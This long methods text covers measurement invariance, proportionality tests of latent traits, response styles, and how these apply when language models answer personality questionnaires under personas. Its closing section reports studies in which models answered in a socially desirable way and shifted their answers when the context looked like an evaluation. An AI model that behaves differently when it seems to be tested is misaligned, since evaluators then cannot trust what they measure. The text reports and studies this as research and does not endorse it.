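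A passed test also gives little guidance on what to call the variable. In an experiment reported in 2022, John Protzko randomly gave 1,500 people one of two versions of a five-item questionnaire. Of these, 782 answered items about the meaning of life, and the other 718 answered items about the meaning of "gavagai", a word that the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for an argument about translation. When Protzko analysed the two versions as one scale given to two groups, invariance held. He concluded that a pass cannot show that two groups were answering about the same thing.

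The result depends on how strictly one tests. The figures below come from a model of all ten items.

| Added requirement | Rise in chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI before | CFI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 29.7 | 8 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Equal intercepts | 57.5 | 8 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Equal error variances | 679.6 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.922 |

The two versions pass the first two steps under the common rule that tolerates a fall of 0.010 in the CFI. The chi-square test rejects both steps, because with 8 degrees of freedom the statistic can rise by only 15.5 at the 5% level. The assumption of equal error variances fails by either standard. The error variances of the nonsense items were about a quarter to a half of those of the real items, so people's answers to the five nonsense items resembled one another more closely. Perhaps people saw little reason to distinguish between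 items about a nonsense word.

*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) concludes that invariance was severely violated in the same comparison. A researcher who stops testing at equal intercepts and uses a lenient limit could miss the violation.

Another reply to Protzko is that the scale did measure something. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) gave 610 people eight items about intelligence, with the word "intelligence" replaced by "gavagai". Of these people, 81.3% said they had given the word a meaning, and their answers had a very different factor structure from those of people who had not. The study followed up work by Andrew Maul, and the paper reports that his own gavagai scale had a reliability of 0.91 and correlated at 0.41 with the real scale. People who read "gavagai" as something like intelligence or purpose can produce one real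 common factor, though not the one a researcher would name from the items. In Protzko's experiment, about 65% of people said they did not know what the word meant, but some of them may still have had a consistent idea in mind while answering.

Random numbers measure nothing, but they can also pass a test of equal loadings. If they replace the nonsense answers in Protzko's data, requiring equal loadings raises chi-square by only 11.0 on 8 degrees of freedom. Random answers have no shared variation, so the model can give the random group any loadings as long as it gives the trait almost no variance. Here it estimated that variance as −0.07, an impossible value that researchers should treat as a warning. Before trusting equal loadings, they should check that the trait varies in both conditions.

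The other four experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* involve manipulations in the ordinary sense. In two, people watched either a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices (puzzles where one completes a pattern of shapes) or an irrelevant video, then took matrix and intelligence tests. The trained group did better on matrices than its level of intelligence predicted, and invariance failed severely. The last two taught a "growth mindset", the belief that people can develop their abilities. The treated and control groups could pass an invariance test before the treatment but not after, while the control group's answers stayed invariant over time.

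These experiments are good evidence that the tests can detect a manipulation that adds something to the answers. They are weaker evidence about passes, because all five had a difference to find. Estimating how often a pass is wrong would also require manipulations that change a different variable in nearly the same proportions.

### Items that influence one another

A factor can appear without any common cause. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a *mutualism* account of intelligence, in which separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes new things easier to remember. Denny Borsboom and others have developed similar *network* accounts of mental disorders, in which insomnia causes tiredness, tiredness causes poor concentration, and no underlying depression has to cause all three.

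A small invented network shows how closely this can imitate a trait. Let each of five items have its own independent source, and let each answer also pick up a tenth of the other four:

answer_j = source_j + 0.1 × (sum of the other four answers)

If the sources have equal variances, every pair of answers correlates at 0.32. A one-factor model with standardised loadings of 0.57 reproduces these correlations exactly. A manipulation that raises all five sources by 0.5 raises each answer by 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83. T0 is zero because the shifts and the loadings are both equal across answers.

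Links between items don't violate proportionality by themselves. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that their theorem holds even if the items affect one another, as long as nothing outside the scale is related to the answers once the trait level is known. To tell a latent trait apart from links between items, one has to intervene on single items.

| Intervention | One trait causes all items | Items influence one another |
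|---|---|---|
| Push all five items equally | Equal shifts | Equal shifts of 0.83 |
| Push item 1 alone, by one unit | Only item 1 moves | Item 1 rises by 1.06 and the others by 0.15 each |
| Push the items as in the first row, but hold item 1 fixed | The other four rise as before | The other four rise by 0.71 instead of 0.83 |

A treatment that acts directly only on insomnia comes close to the second intervention. If the patients' tiredness and concentration improve as well, that is evidence for a network. But a single follow-up is ambiguous, since a small rise in the trait plus a direct effect of 0.91 on item 1 would produce the same five shifts. Repeated measurement helps, because in a network the other items should change later, starting with those most strongly linked to sleep. The third intervention is more decisive but hard to carry out, because researchers can keep somebody's hours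 of sleep constant but can't easily do the same for sadness.

### What a rejection rules out

A rejection by T0 or T1 doesn't show which assumption failed. Ceiling effects can cause a rejection even when the manipulation acts only through the trait, and for T0 so can correlated errors.

Manipulation B may have raised extraversion and, separately, taught people to talk to strangers. It may instead have acted only through traits, if the scale measures two and B raised just one. The coaching results suggest something like this, since sociability rose far more than assertiveness. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say the true structure may include effects on both the trait and the items, several related traits, or no trait at all, and that choosing between these requires other methods. They suggest dropping the regret item from the life-satisfaction scale as one possible repair. The remaining four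 items might then be related to mortality in the expected proportions, but they could still fail the test with other outcomes or with treatments.

Measuring the mediator directly wouldn't make rejections unambiguous either. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, test whether treatment and outcome are independent given observed mediators, the same condition that defines full mediation by a trait. With a randomised treatment, a rejection means that the treatment has a direct effect, that something unmeasured affects both mediator and outcome, or both. They applied the test to a trial of therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and to an experiment in Saudi Arabia that informed people about social norms on women's employment. It rejected in both, without showing which assumption had failed. With a latent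 mediator, a rejection could also mean that the equation linking the trait to the items is wrong.

A manipulation with direct effects can also change how well a scale fits one factor. Suppose half the population has had manipulation C, which adds 0.50 to items 1 and 2. Across the whole population, the covariance between the two items rises from 0.56 to 0.62, because half the people have the extra 0.50 on both items and the rest have it on neither. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn that a factor model that once fitted well can stop fitting in this way as a treatment spreads.

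VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would count results in the expected proportions across many treatments and many outcomes as evidence, though not proof, that one trait is at work to a reasonable approximation. The strength of that evidence depends on which alternatives the tests could have ruled out. Suppose ten manipulations each added 0.30 to every item of the running-example scale. With 200 people per condition, all ten would pass only about 3% of the time, so ten passes would be strong evidence against that explanation. They would be no evidence against it if the scale had equal loadings. Until there is evidence for a single trait, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend analysing the items one at a time, and consider it wrong to criticise researchers for doing so. They also note that invariance between treated and untreated people leaves open whether the items predict later outcomes equally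 well.

### Whether a comparison requires invariance

Many psychologists think groups should not be compared after a failed test. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, hold that without invariance a construct may have a different structure or meaning in each group, so comparing the groups' averages is not meaningful. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, explicitly apply this requirement to experimental conditions too.

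*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that the requirement is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. Cross-cultural researchers often expect a concept to take a somewhat different form in each country, so a test that penalises such differences would work against their purpose.

The statistical argument against requiring scalar invariance is broader. Scalar invariance rules out any interaction between items and groups in the ratio of shift to loading, but researchers often average over interactions. A drug that helps some patients more than others still has an average effect, and manipulation B has a well-defined average effect of 0.30 on the five items. Dropping an item would change this average, but that need not matter if everyone uses the same questionnaire. An item that behaves differently in one group may still belong to the concept, in which case removing it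 makes the measure worse.

The usual remedies have problems too. If most items have no direct effect, a researcher should discount the few that stand out. If direct effects scatter evenly around zero, it makes more sense to keep every item. A scale with five or ten items rarely provides enough information to tell which is true, so the answer depends partly on the method chosen. With three or more groups, freeing different items for different groups also means that each comparison may rest on different items. Manipulation B might be compared with the control on items 2 to 5, a second manipulation with the control on items 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the two manipulations with each other on yet another set.

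The dispute depends largely on what one takes the trait to be. If extraversion is just a name for the answers to these five items, B raised it, and no test is needed to show that. If extraversion causes the answers, the average of 0.30 does not show how much B changed it, or whether B changed it at all. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* takes the second view and treats invariance as a causal concept that can be represented with the same kind of path diagrams as any other causal claim. On this view, a violation is a finding about what influences the answers and is worth explaining in its own right.

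For experiments the second view seems better, because the usual claim is that a treatment changed the person and not just the score. The critics are still right that a failed test is a poor reason to delete items until the rest agree. They suggest, for example, keeping all the items and counting their disagreement as additional uncertainty, as in the random-effects analysis of the antidepressant trials. For manipulation B, this gives the average shift a standard error of 0.20. With that much uncertainty, an effect of 0.30 is clear evidence that B changed these five answers, but not that it would raise answers to other items of the same kind.

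## Where the variation comes from when a language model answers

T0 and the invariance tests require loadings, which can be estimated only if respondents differ in the trait. A sample of 400 people will differ, but a language model answering 400 times with one fixed prompt is more like a single person filling in the same questionnaire 400 times. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The standard deviations of their trait scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.39 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people. GPT-4o's extraversion scores had about a tenth of the human variance.

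Using loadings from a human sample instead is risky because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, loadings validated on people need not hold for a model. The experimenter therefore has to create variation, and the meaning of "latent trait" depends on how they create it.

### Four ways to produce respondents

The simplest way to get variation is to run the same prompt many times. For each item, the model assigns a probability to every answer option, and each run draws one option. If the experimenter asks each item in a separate call, the draws are independent, so the covariance between any two items is zero apart from chance and there are no loadings to estimate. If the whole questionnaire is in one call, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones, so the answers can covary. The "trait" would then be something that differs from run to run, such as a tone set by the first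 few answers. That resembles a network of items that influence one another more than it resembles a common cause.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tried this in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, comparing answers from 401 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with those of 365 people. One prompt contained both the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits with ten items each, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis. On the dark-trait scale, the other two models' answers failed a standard check of whether items share enough variance for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor model produced correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. When Peereboom and colleagues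 let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

These problems did not show up in the total scores. GPT-4's scores on honesty and humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, as theory predicts, so a researcher who checked only the scores would have taken this as evidence that the questionnaires work. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in these models. But their design assumed that a model resembles a population of many respondents, and they acknowledge that if it resembles an individual, nobody could validate a questionnaire on it in this way. If the trait hardly varies between runs, one would expect an incoherent factor structure whether or not the model has the trait.

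Experimenters can also reword the prompt. The respondents then differ only in the wording of their prompts, and the trait would be a disposition that some wordings bring out more strongly than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audited 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that wording affects their answers. When the same simulated people answered in Lithuanian and in English, the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in one language. Loadings estimated from such differences show which items shift together when the wording changes, and these need not be the items that extraverted people endorse.

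Another option is to give the model many *background personas*, descriptions of different people that do not mention the trait under study. The trait then varies between the characters the model portrays, and the loadings show which answers go together in its portrayals. This source produces much more stable variation. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from participants in the European Social Survey and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. When they ran 1,000 of the personas three times with GPT-5-mini, stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in answers on average.

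However, the loadings then depend on what the descriptions mention. The survey personas included statements of personal values. How much a persona valued following rules accounted for 67% of what could be predicted from the persona about GPT-5-mini's answer on whether children should learn obedience. If the personas had left out that value, the obedience question would have covaried differently with the other questions.

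Using many different models as respondents comes closest to the human case, because psychologists define personality through differences between individuals. The trait would be a stable difference between models. But there are few models. With 25, a correlation between two unrelated items has a standard error of about 0.2, so chance alone will often produce correlations of 0.3. The models are also not independent. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė grouped their 37 models by the similarity of their answers, most fell into one large cluster that included all the major vendors. Even precise loadings would describe how models differ from one another, whereas a persona prompt or a steering vector changes a single model. Items that correlate across models need not move together when one model changes, and a component that many items share across models may also reflect a response style.

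### When the prompt names the trait

Many experimenters produce variation by naming the trait in the persona itself. For example, they might describe a character as introverted, average or extraverted. Code these levels as −1, 0 and 1, and let r_j be how much the answer to item j changes from one level to the next:

answer_j = baseline_j + r_j × level + error_j

The equation contains no latent trait. The effects r_j could come from a general representation of extraversion in the model, or from a word in the prompt that also appears in one item. If the experimenter asks the items in separate calls, the errors are independent, and the items covary only because the level varies:

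covariance of items i and j = r_i × r_j × variance of the level

This is the one-factor pattern, in which each covariance is the product of two loadings. A factor analysis will therefore fit perfectly and give

loading_j = r_j × standard deviation of the level

Now suppose that the researcher uses the same prompt as the manipulation, and compares characters described as extraverted with those described as average. Item j shifts by r_j, so

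shift_j / loading_j = 1 / standard deviation of the level

The ratio is the same for every item, whatever the values of r_j. The loadings are the shifts multiplied by a constant, so the proportionality test passes by construction.

Manipulation B, which raised item 1 by 1.10 and each of the other four by 0.10, shows how much this can hide. Suppose a prompt makes the model introverted, average or extraverted equally often, and each step up has these effects. If the levels are one unit apart, their standard deviation is 0.82. Factor analysis then gives a loading of 0.90 for item 1 and 0.08 for each of the others, so the ratio of shift to loading is 1.22 for every item and T0 is zero. With the original loadings, which ran from 0.8 to 0.4, T0 for the same shifts was about 139.

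If an item reaches the top of the answer scale at the highest level, the equation no longer holds exactly and T0 may reject. That rejection would show only that the item's response is not linear. T1 doesn't help, because the levels are doses of one manipulation.

Data of this kind are common. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, for example, drew its personas' trait levels at random to make the answers vary as much as possible. This suited its purpose of relating the wording of the models' explanations to the questionnaire scores. But if a researcher gave such personas a Big Five questionnaire and factor-analysed the answers, five well-separated factors could appear simply because each persona's five trait levels were drawn separately.

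A weaker form of the problem arises when a researcher pools the manipulated and control answers before estimating loadings. With equal numbers of answers in each condition, the covariance between two items includes a quarter of the product of their shifts, which pulls the estimated loadings towards the shifts.

### Estimating loadings from unrelated variation

The remedy is to estimate the loadings within the control condition, from variation unrelated to the manipulation. A researcher could write 500 background personas that mention jobs, hobbies and families but not extraversion, and that reuse no wording from the items. The model answers the scale as each persona without the manipulation, and the covariances among these answers give the loadings. The researcher then adds the manipulation to the same 500 personas and measures the shifts. Because the loadings no longer depend on the shifts,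 T0 can fail. It now tests whether the manipulation shifts the answers in the same proportions in which they already differed between personas.

This works only if the trait varies among the background personas. If all 500 characters are about equally extraverted, the estimated loadings will be close to zero and mostly noise, so the experimenter should check the trait's variance first. The trait is more likely to vary among personas with rich descriptions of habits and interests than among personas that list only age, sex and occupation, but rich descriptions are also more likely to contain a phrase that closely matches one item. Describing a character as someone who loves parties raises the loading of the item about parties for the same reason that a persona prompt could raise that item's average.

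### One call or many

A researcher can put the whole questionnaire into one call or ask each item in a separate call. In a single call, a manipulation that directly changes the answer to item 1 may also shift the later answers to match, because the model generates them from text that includes the changed answer. This spread looks like a change in the trait, and separate calls prevent it.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested five models and 30 simulated employees with all 68 items in one call, one call for each questionnaire, or 12 calls, one for each subscale. Subscale scores differed between one call and separate questionnaires by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. With 12 calls, the difference reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. They interpret this as a loss of consistency when the persona starts afresh in every call. It could equally mean that much of the consistency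 in a single call comes from the earlier answers rather than the persona. Their factor statistics can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only the single-call mode.

Two modes can have equal averages but very different covariances, and the loadings depend on the covariances. The modes may therefore not be equivalent, even though an earlier study by Miotto and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-3.5's total scores on a values questionnaire when the model could see its previous answers. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines (2025)*, a study of answers about self-regulated learning, found inconsistent answers even without personas. It speculates that describing a persona and asking how that person would answer the whole questionnaire might give more coherent profiles. That coherence would not help here if it came from the model matching its answers to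 one another.

In a single call, the experimenter can easily write a chosen answer to item 1 into the conversation and see whether the manipulation's effect on items 2 to 5 changes. Holding one answer fixed while the others vary is hard to do with people.

### Probabilities, samples and constant answers

With some models, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer option instead of sampling an answer. Suppose the probabilities of answering 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15. The expected answer is 3.55, which can be calculated from one call. A single sampled answer has a standard deviation of 1.02, so estimating the expected answer with a standard error of 0.10 would take about 100 samples.

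Probabilities can also show a change when the most likely answer stays the same. Suppose a manipulation changes the probabilities to 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.35. The expected answer rises to 4.06. The *temperature* setting controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which is 4 in both conditions, so the manipulation appears to have no effect on the item.

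Expected answers contain no sampling noise, so they correlate more strongly with one another than sampled answers do. Loadings in scale points should be the same on average for both, but standardised loadings and reliabilities will be higher for expected answers and should not be compared with human values. The probabilities of the first word can also describe a different way of answering from the one that users of the model see. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began their reply with a digit, it was overwhelmingly a 3, while replies that began with words and gave a number later had a very different distribution.

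Items with no variance create a problem that more runs may not solve. GPT-4 Turbo answered 1 ("not at all like me") to all eight sadistic-cruelty items in each of the 401 runs that Peereboom and colleagues collected. Such an item's correlation with any other item is undefined, and its loading in scale points is zero, so any shift violates proportionality. If a persona prompt raised the answer from 1 to 3, the cause could be a direct effect on the item or a rise in a trait that had been too low to affect the answer. Dropping the item would remove what may be the largest effect in the experiment. Answer probabilities can help, because the chance of answering 1 might be 0.98 for some personas and 0.999 for others even though every sampled answer is a 1. An ordinal model can use such differences to estimate a loading.

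### Thousands of cheap runs

Petrov and colleagues made 239,200 separate calls for one study. Experiments this large can detect departures from proportionality that are too small to matter. Suppose manipulation A, which raised the trait by 0.5, also has a direct effect of 0.02 on item 3, one fifteenth of the 0.30 by which the trait moves that item. Under the same simplifying assumptions as in the earlier calculations for T0, about 45,000 independent respondents per condition would give an 80% chance of rejecting full mediation. With two conditions and a separate call for each of five items, that is 450,000 short calls. A p-value from such an experiment is not very informative, so the researcher should report the size of the direct effects or use an equivalence test.

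Those calculations assume independent respondents, and repeated runs of one persona are not independent. If a share ICC of the variance comes from stable differences between personas (the *intraclass correlation*), then k runs of one persona are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

independent respondents for estimating an average over personas. With the value of 0.825 that Suchecki and Florès report, three runs are worth 1.13 respondents, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.21. A researcher who runs 100 personas 100 times each has 10,000 rows of data but the information of about 121 respondents. If the two conditions use different personas and the analysis treats the rows as independent, its standard errors will be about nine times too small. Using the same personas in both conditions removes their stable differences from the comparison, but the persona is still the unit. The analysis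 should resample whole personas, with all their runs, when it estimates uncertainty.

At temperature zero, repeated runs are nearly identical, so there is almost no sampling error and a p-value can only reflect the choice of personas. Adding personas does not help the results generalise to other models, because an experiment on one model has a sample size of one for claims about language models in general.

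Simulating more respondents also does little to make a model's answers more like human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored similarity to the human data on a scale from 0 to 1. When they increased the number of simulated respondents from 10 to 200, the best model's score rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The score of a statistical generator fitted to the human answers, with no language model, rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

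### Factor analyses of persona-conditioned answers

Results from the studies that did vary the persona range from no recoverable structure to a clearer structure than in people. These differences are largely due to what the personas contained.

Petrov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 150 generic personas and 1,000 specific ones. Each generic persona was four or five everyday sentences about a person, taken from a public dataset. Each specific persona described a real participant in a BBC survey, mostly by demographic details such as age, education, income and number of children. The models answered 104 items, including a Big Five questionnaire, with a separate call for each item and the temperature set to zero. In the table, a higher IFI (an index related to the CFI) and a lower RMSEA mean a better fit to the five-factor model.

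| Respondents | Loadings | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the BBC survey | Reference | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, generic personas | Mostly below 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, generic personas | Close to human, except neuroticism | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, specific personas | Mostly below 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, specific personas | No usable solution | – | – |

With generic personas, GPT-4's answers reached the usual reliability threshold, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70, on all 13 subscales. Alpha measures how consistently items vary together. With specific personas, only four subscales reached the threshold for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. The estimation for GPT-4 with specific personas failed because the covariance matrix implied a negative variance for some combination of variables, which is impossible. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to very high covariances between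 the traits.

The RMSEA for GPT-3.5 with specific personas equals the human value, but the loadings are low. When items are only weakly related, there is little covariance to explain, so a factor model can fit well even if the scale is poor. Petrov and colleagues suggest that demographic details are only weakly related to personality, while the generic personas mention how people behave. If so, the specific personas did not vary the trait enough, and the low loadings are weak evidence about how the language models represent it. The comparison also confounds the kind of persona with the number of personas, and 150 respondents are few for a 44-item questionnaire.

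*Personality Traits in Large Language Models (2023)*, whose generic personas Petrov and colleagues adopted, did not use conventional factor analysis as a check. It argued that a total score needs no particular factor structure if it is reliable and predicts what it should. That may be enough for ranking models, but T0 requires loadings. An exploratory analysis of the 13 models whose answers were sufficiently correlated found a clearer structure in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

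*Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported the clearest structure. GPT-4 played real people with known Big Five profiles, and its answers were more internally consistent than the people's own and formed more distinct factors. Its scores also agreed closely with theirs. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can follow a personality description, although its performance weakened as the roles became more complex. But when the personas contain the trait levels, clean factors are expected because of the circularity, so loadings from such data can't be used to test whether a personality prompt acts through one trait.

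Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoid this circularity in their audit because their personas contained only demographic and workplace details. They compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on four questionnaires about work and change, using 100 personas built from the same employees. They compared factor structures using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. Because their procedure searched for the best match between factors, even unrelated loadings could produce a high coefficient, so they also calculated it after shuffling the items.

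| Questionnaire | Average congruence with humans | Average after shuffling items | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest congruence in the table, but much of that congruence would have arisen by chance. Work performance is the only one for which every model with a usable solution reproduced the human structure better than shuffled items did.

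The models' answers also distinguished between subscales less clearly than people's did. By a standard criterion, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too strongly related to count as separate, compared with 33% in the human data. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the shared variance into a general factor common to all items and factors for the subscales, the general factor had a larger share than in humans on all four questionnaires, by 0.08 to 0.12 on average. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in their 15 attitude questions, where the answers effectively occupied 9.67 independent dimensions for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

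Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė offer two untested explanations. The model may reduce a detailed persona to one overall direction, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every related item. It may also choose an answer early in the call, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it. In either case, the estimated loadings may mainly measure how strongly each item reflects a general tendency to answer favourably. A manipulation that strengthens this tendency could then pass a test of proportional shifts without changing the trait.

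## Response styles that imitate or hide a trait change

Some people agree with most statements, whatever the statements are about. Psychologists call this *acquiescence*, or agreement bias. Others choose the answers that make the best impression, which is called *socially desirable responding*. Both are response styles, and in a factor model each acts as a second common cause of the answers, next to the trait:

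X_j = intercept_j + loading_j × trait + weight_j × style + error_j

Researchers usually set the weights for agreement bias to 1 for every item, because the push towards "agree" doesn't depend on what the item is about. For desirability, the weight is positive if agreeing with the item is flattering and negative if it is embarrassing. A manipulation that changes either style shifts answers to many items at once, so it can look like a trait change.

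### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Suppose an extraversion scale has three forward-keyed items, such as "I start conversations", with loadings of 0.6, and three reverse-keyed items, such as "I say little at parties", with loadings of −0.6. The table shows how three manipulations shift the raw answers.

| | Trait rises by 0.5 | Push of 0.30 towards "agree" | Trait rises by 0.5, with a push of 0.30 towards "disagree" |
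|---|---|---|---|
| Each forward-keyed item | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Each reverse-keyed item | −0.30 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| Total of the three forward-keyed items | +0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Total of all six, after reversing the scoring of the reverse-keyed items | +1.80 | 0 | +1.80 |

A researcher who uses only the forward-keyed items will see the same rise whether the trait changes or the manipulation pushes answers towards "agree". In the last column, they will see no effect even though the trait rose.

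Reverse-keyed items also help distinguish an agreement style from the trait using covariances within the control condition. If the trait variance is 1, a covariance of 0.36 between two forward-keyed items could come either from loadings of 0.6 with no agreement style, or from loadings of 0.5 and an agreement style with a variance of 0.11 (0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36). The covariance between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item differs in the two cases. It is −0.36 without the style and −0.25 + 0.11 = −0.14 with it.

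When the loadings have equal size, two simple averages separate the effects:

shift due to the trait = (forward shift − reverse shift) / 2

shift due to agreement = (forward shift + reverse shift) / 2

In the last column, these give 0.30 and −0.30. Dividing 0.30 by the loading of 0.6 recovers the trait change of 0.5.

Agreement bias does not shift the total score of a balanced scale, which has as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, because its effects on the two kinds of item cancel. It still affects the single items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that a model of the items in this balanced questionnaire fitted substantially better with a factor for agreement bias. The bias also affects the tests of proportional shifts. Under the simplifying assumptions used earlier for T0, a shift of 0.30 towards "agree" on the six items would give a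 T0 of about 84 on 5 degrees of freedom with 200 people per condition, although the total score would not change.

### A response-style factor in the MIMIC model

To estimate both changes at once, one can add the style to the MIMIC model, which already lets the condition affect the trait (β) and single items (δ_j):

style = γ × condition + residual

X_j = intercept_j + loading_j × trait + style + δ_j × condition + error_j

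Here γ is the manipulation's effect on the style. The expected shift becomes

shift_j = loading_j × β + γ + δ_j

*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* uses a factor of this kind, called a random intercept because it raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. The factor has a loading of 1 on every item and is uncorrelated with the trait. According to the paper, the method makes sense only for scales with reverse-keyed items.

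If there are no direct effects, the item shifts plotted against the loadings lie on a straight line whose slope is the trait change β and whose intercept is the agreement push γ. A scale whose items all have the same loading can't separate β from γ, because fitting a line takes at least two different loadings. Forward-keyed items with unequal loadings can separate them, but imprecisely. In the running example, whose loadings run from 0.8 to 0.4, allowing for an agreement push raises the standard error of the trait change from 0.11 to 0.26 with 200 people per condition. Manipulation A's effect of 0.5 would then fall just short of significance. For the scale with three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, the standard error is 0.11 with or without γ.

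A model that includes direct effects needs two anchor items with different loadings, preferably one keyed in each direction. Without anchors, adding any number to γ and subtracting it from every δ_j leaves the shifts unchanged, so a push towards "agree" produces the same shifts as equal direct effects on all items.

It also matters whether the push is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this assumption improbable, partly because many reverse-keyed items contain a negation. If a push raises forward-keyed answers by 0.30 but reverse-keyed answers by only 0.10, the model's estimate of the trait will rise by 0.17 even though the trait has not changed. Ceilings can also make the push unequal. If people already give the highest answer to the forward-keyed items, a push towards "agree" can move only the reverse-keyed ones, and the trait will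 appear to fall.

Invariance tests sometimes detect a response style. In *More than just noise*, attentive and careless respondents had nearly equal loadings, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.020, which is consistent with agreement bias among the careless. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) recommends modelling the response style when it is the only reason that invariance fails, because the trait can then still be compared. But passing an invariance test is weak evidence that groups do not differ in response style. Aichholzer compared educational groups on two short Big Five scales, with and without a random intercept to control for agreement bias. The control hardly changed the conclusions about invariance, and he judged invariance tests unsuitable for detecting differences in agreement bias.

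### Socially desirable answers

Reverse-keyed items help much less against desirability. Most people would rather be someone who starts conversations than someone who says little, so the desirability weights tend to have the same signs as the loadings. An instruction to make a good impression will raise answers to forward-keyed items and lower answers to reverse-keyed ones, as in the first column of the table. The whole effect will then appear as a trait change in the two averages.

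Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, deliberately induced a response style that imitates a trait change. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 60 statements as each persona, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The persona stayed the same, so the researchers treated any change as a distortion. They estimated trait scores with an item response model that had the same item parameters under both instructions. For all nine language models, neuroticism scores fell and scores on the other four traits rose, all in the desirable direction, and all 45 shifts were significant. Estimating latent scores instead of adding up answers did not prevent the distortion, because an item response model without direct effects or a style factor can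 represent the shifts only as trait changes.

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated them as almost equally desirable. The models being tested chose the more accurate statement in each pair. This choice depends on the difference between the statements, so a push that raises both equally cancels out. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The estimated profiles matched the personas somewhat less well than before, although most correlations stayed above 0.50. The comparison slightly disadvantages the paired format because it produced half as many answers.

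This format can also hide a real effect. If a manipulation raised both traits in a pair by the same amount, and the two statements had equal loadings, the choice between them would not change. A less restrictive remedy is to include items for which a high trait level is embarrassing, such as "I talk over other people" for extraversion. The desirability weights are then no longer proportional to the loadings, so researchers can estimate a desirability factor like the agreement factor, using ratings of the items' desirability as its weights.

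The number of questions in a prompt can change how socially desirable a model's answers are. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its extraversion rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once, which suggests that the models adjust their answers when the context looks like an evaluation.

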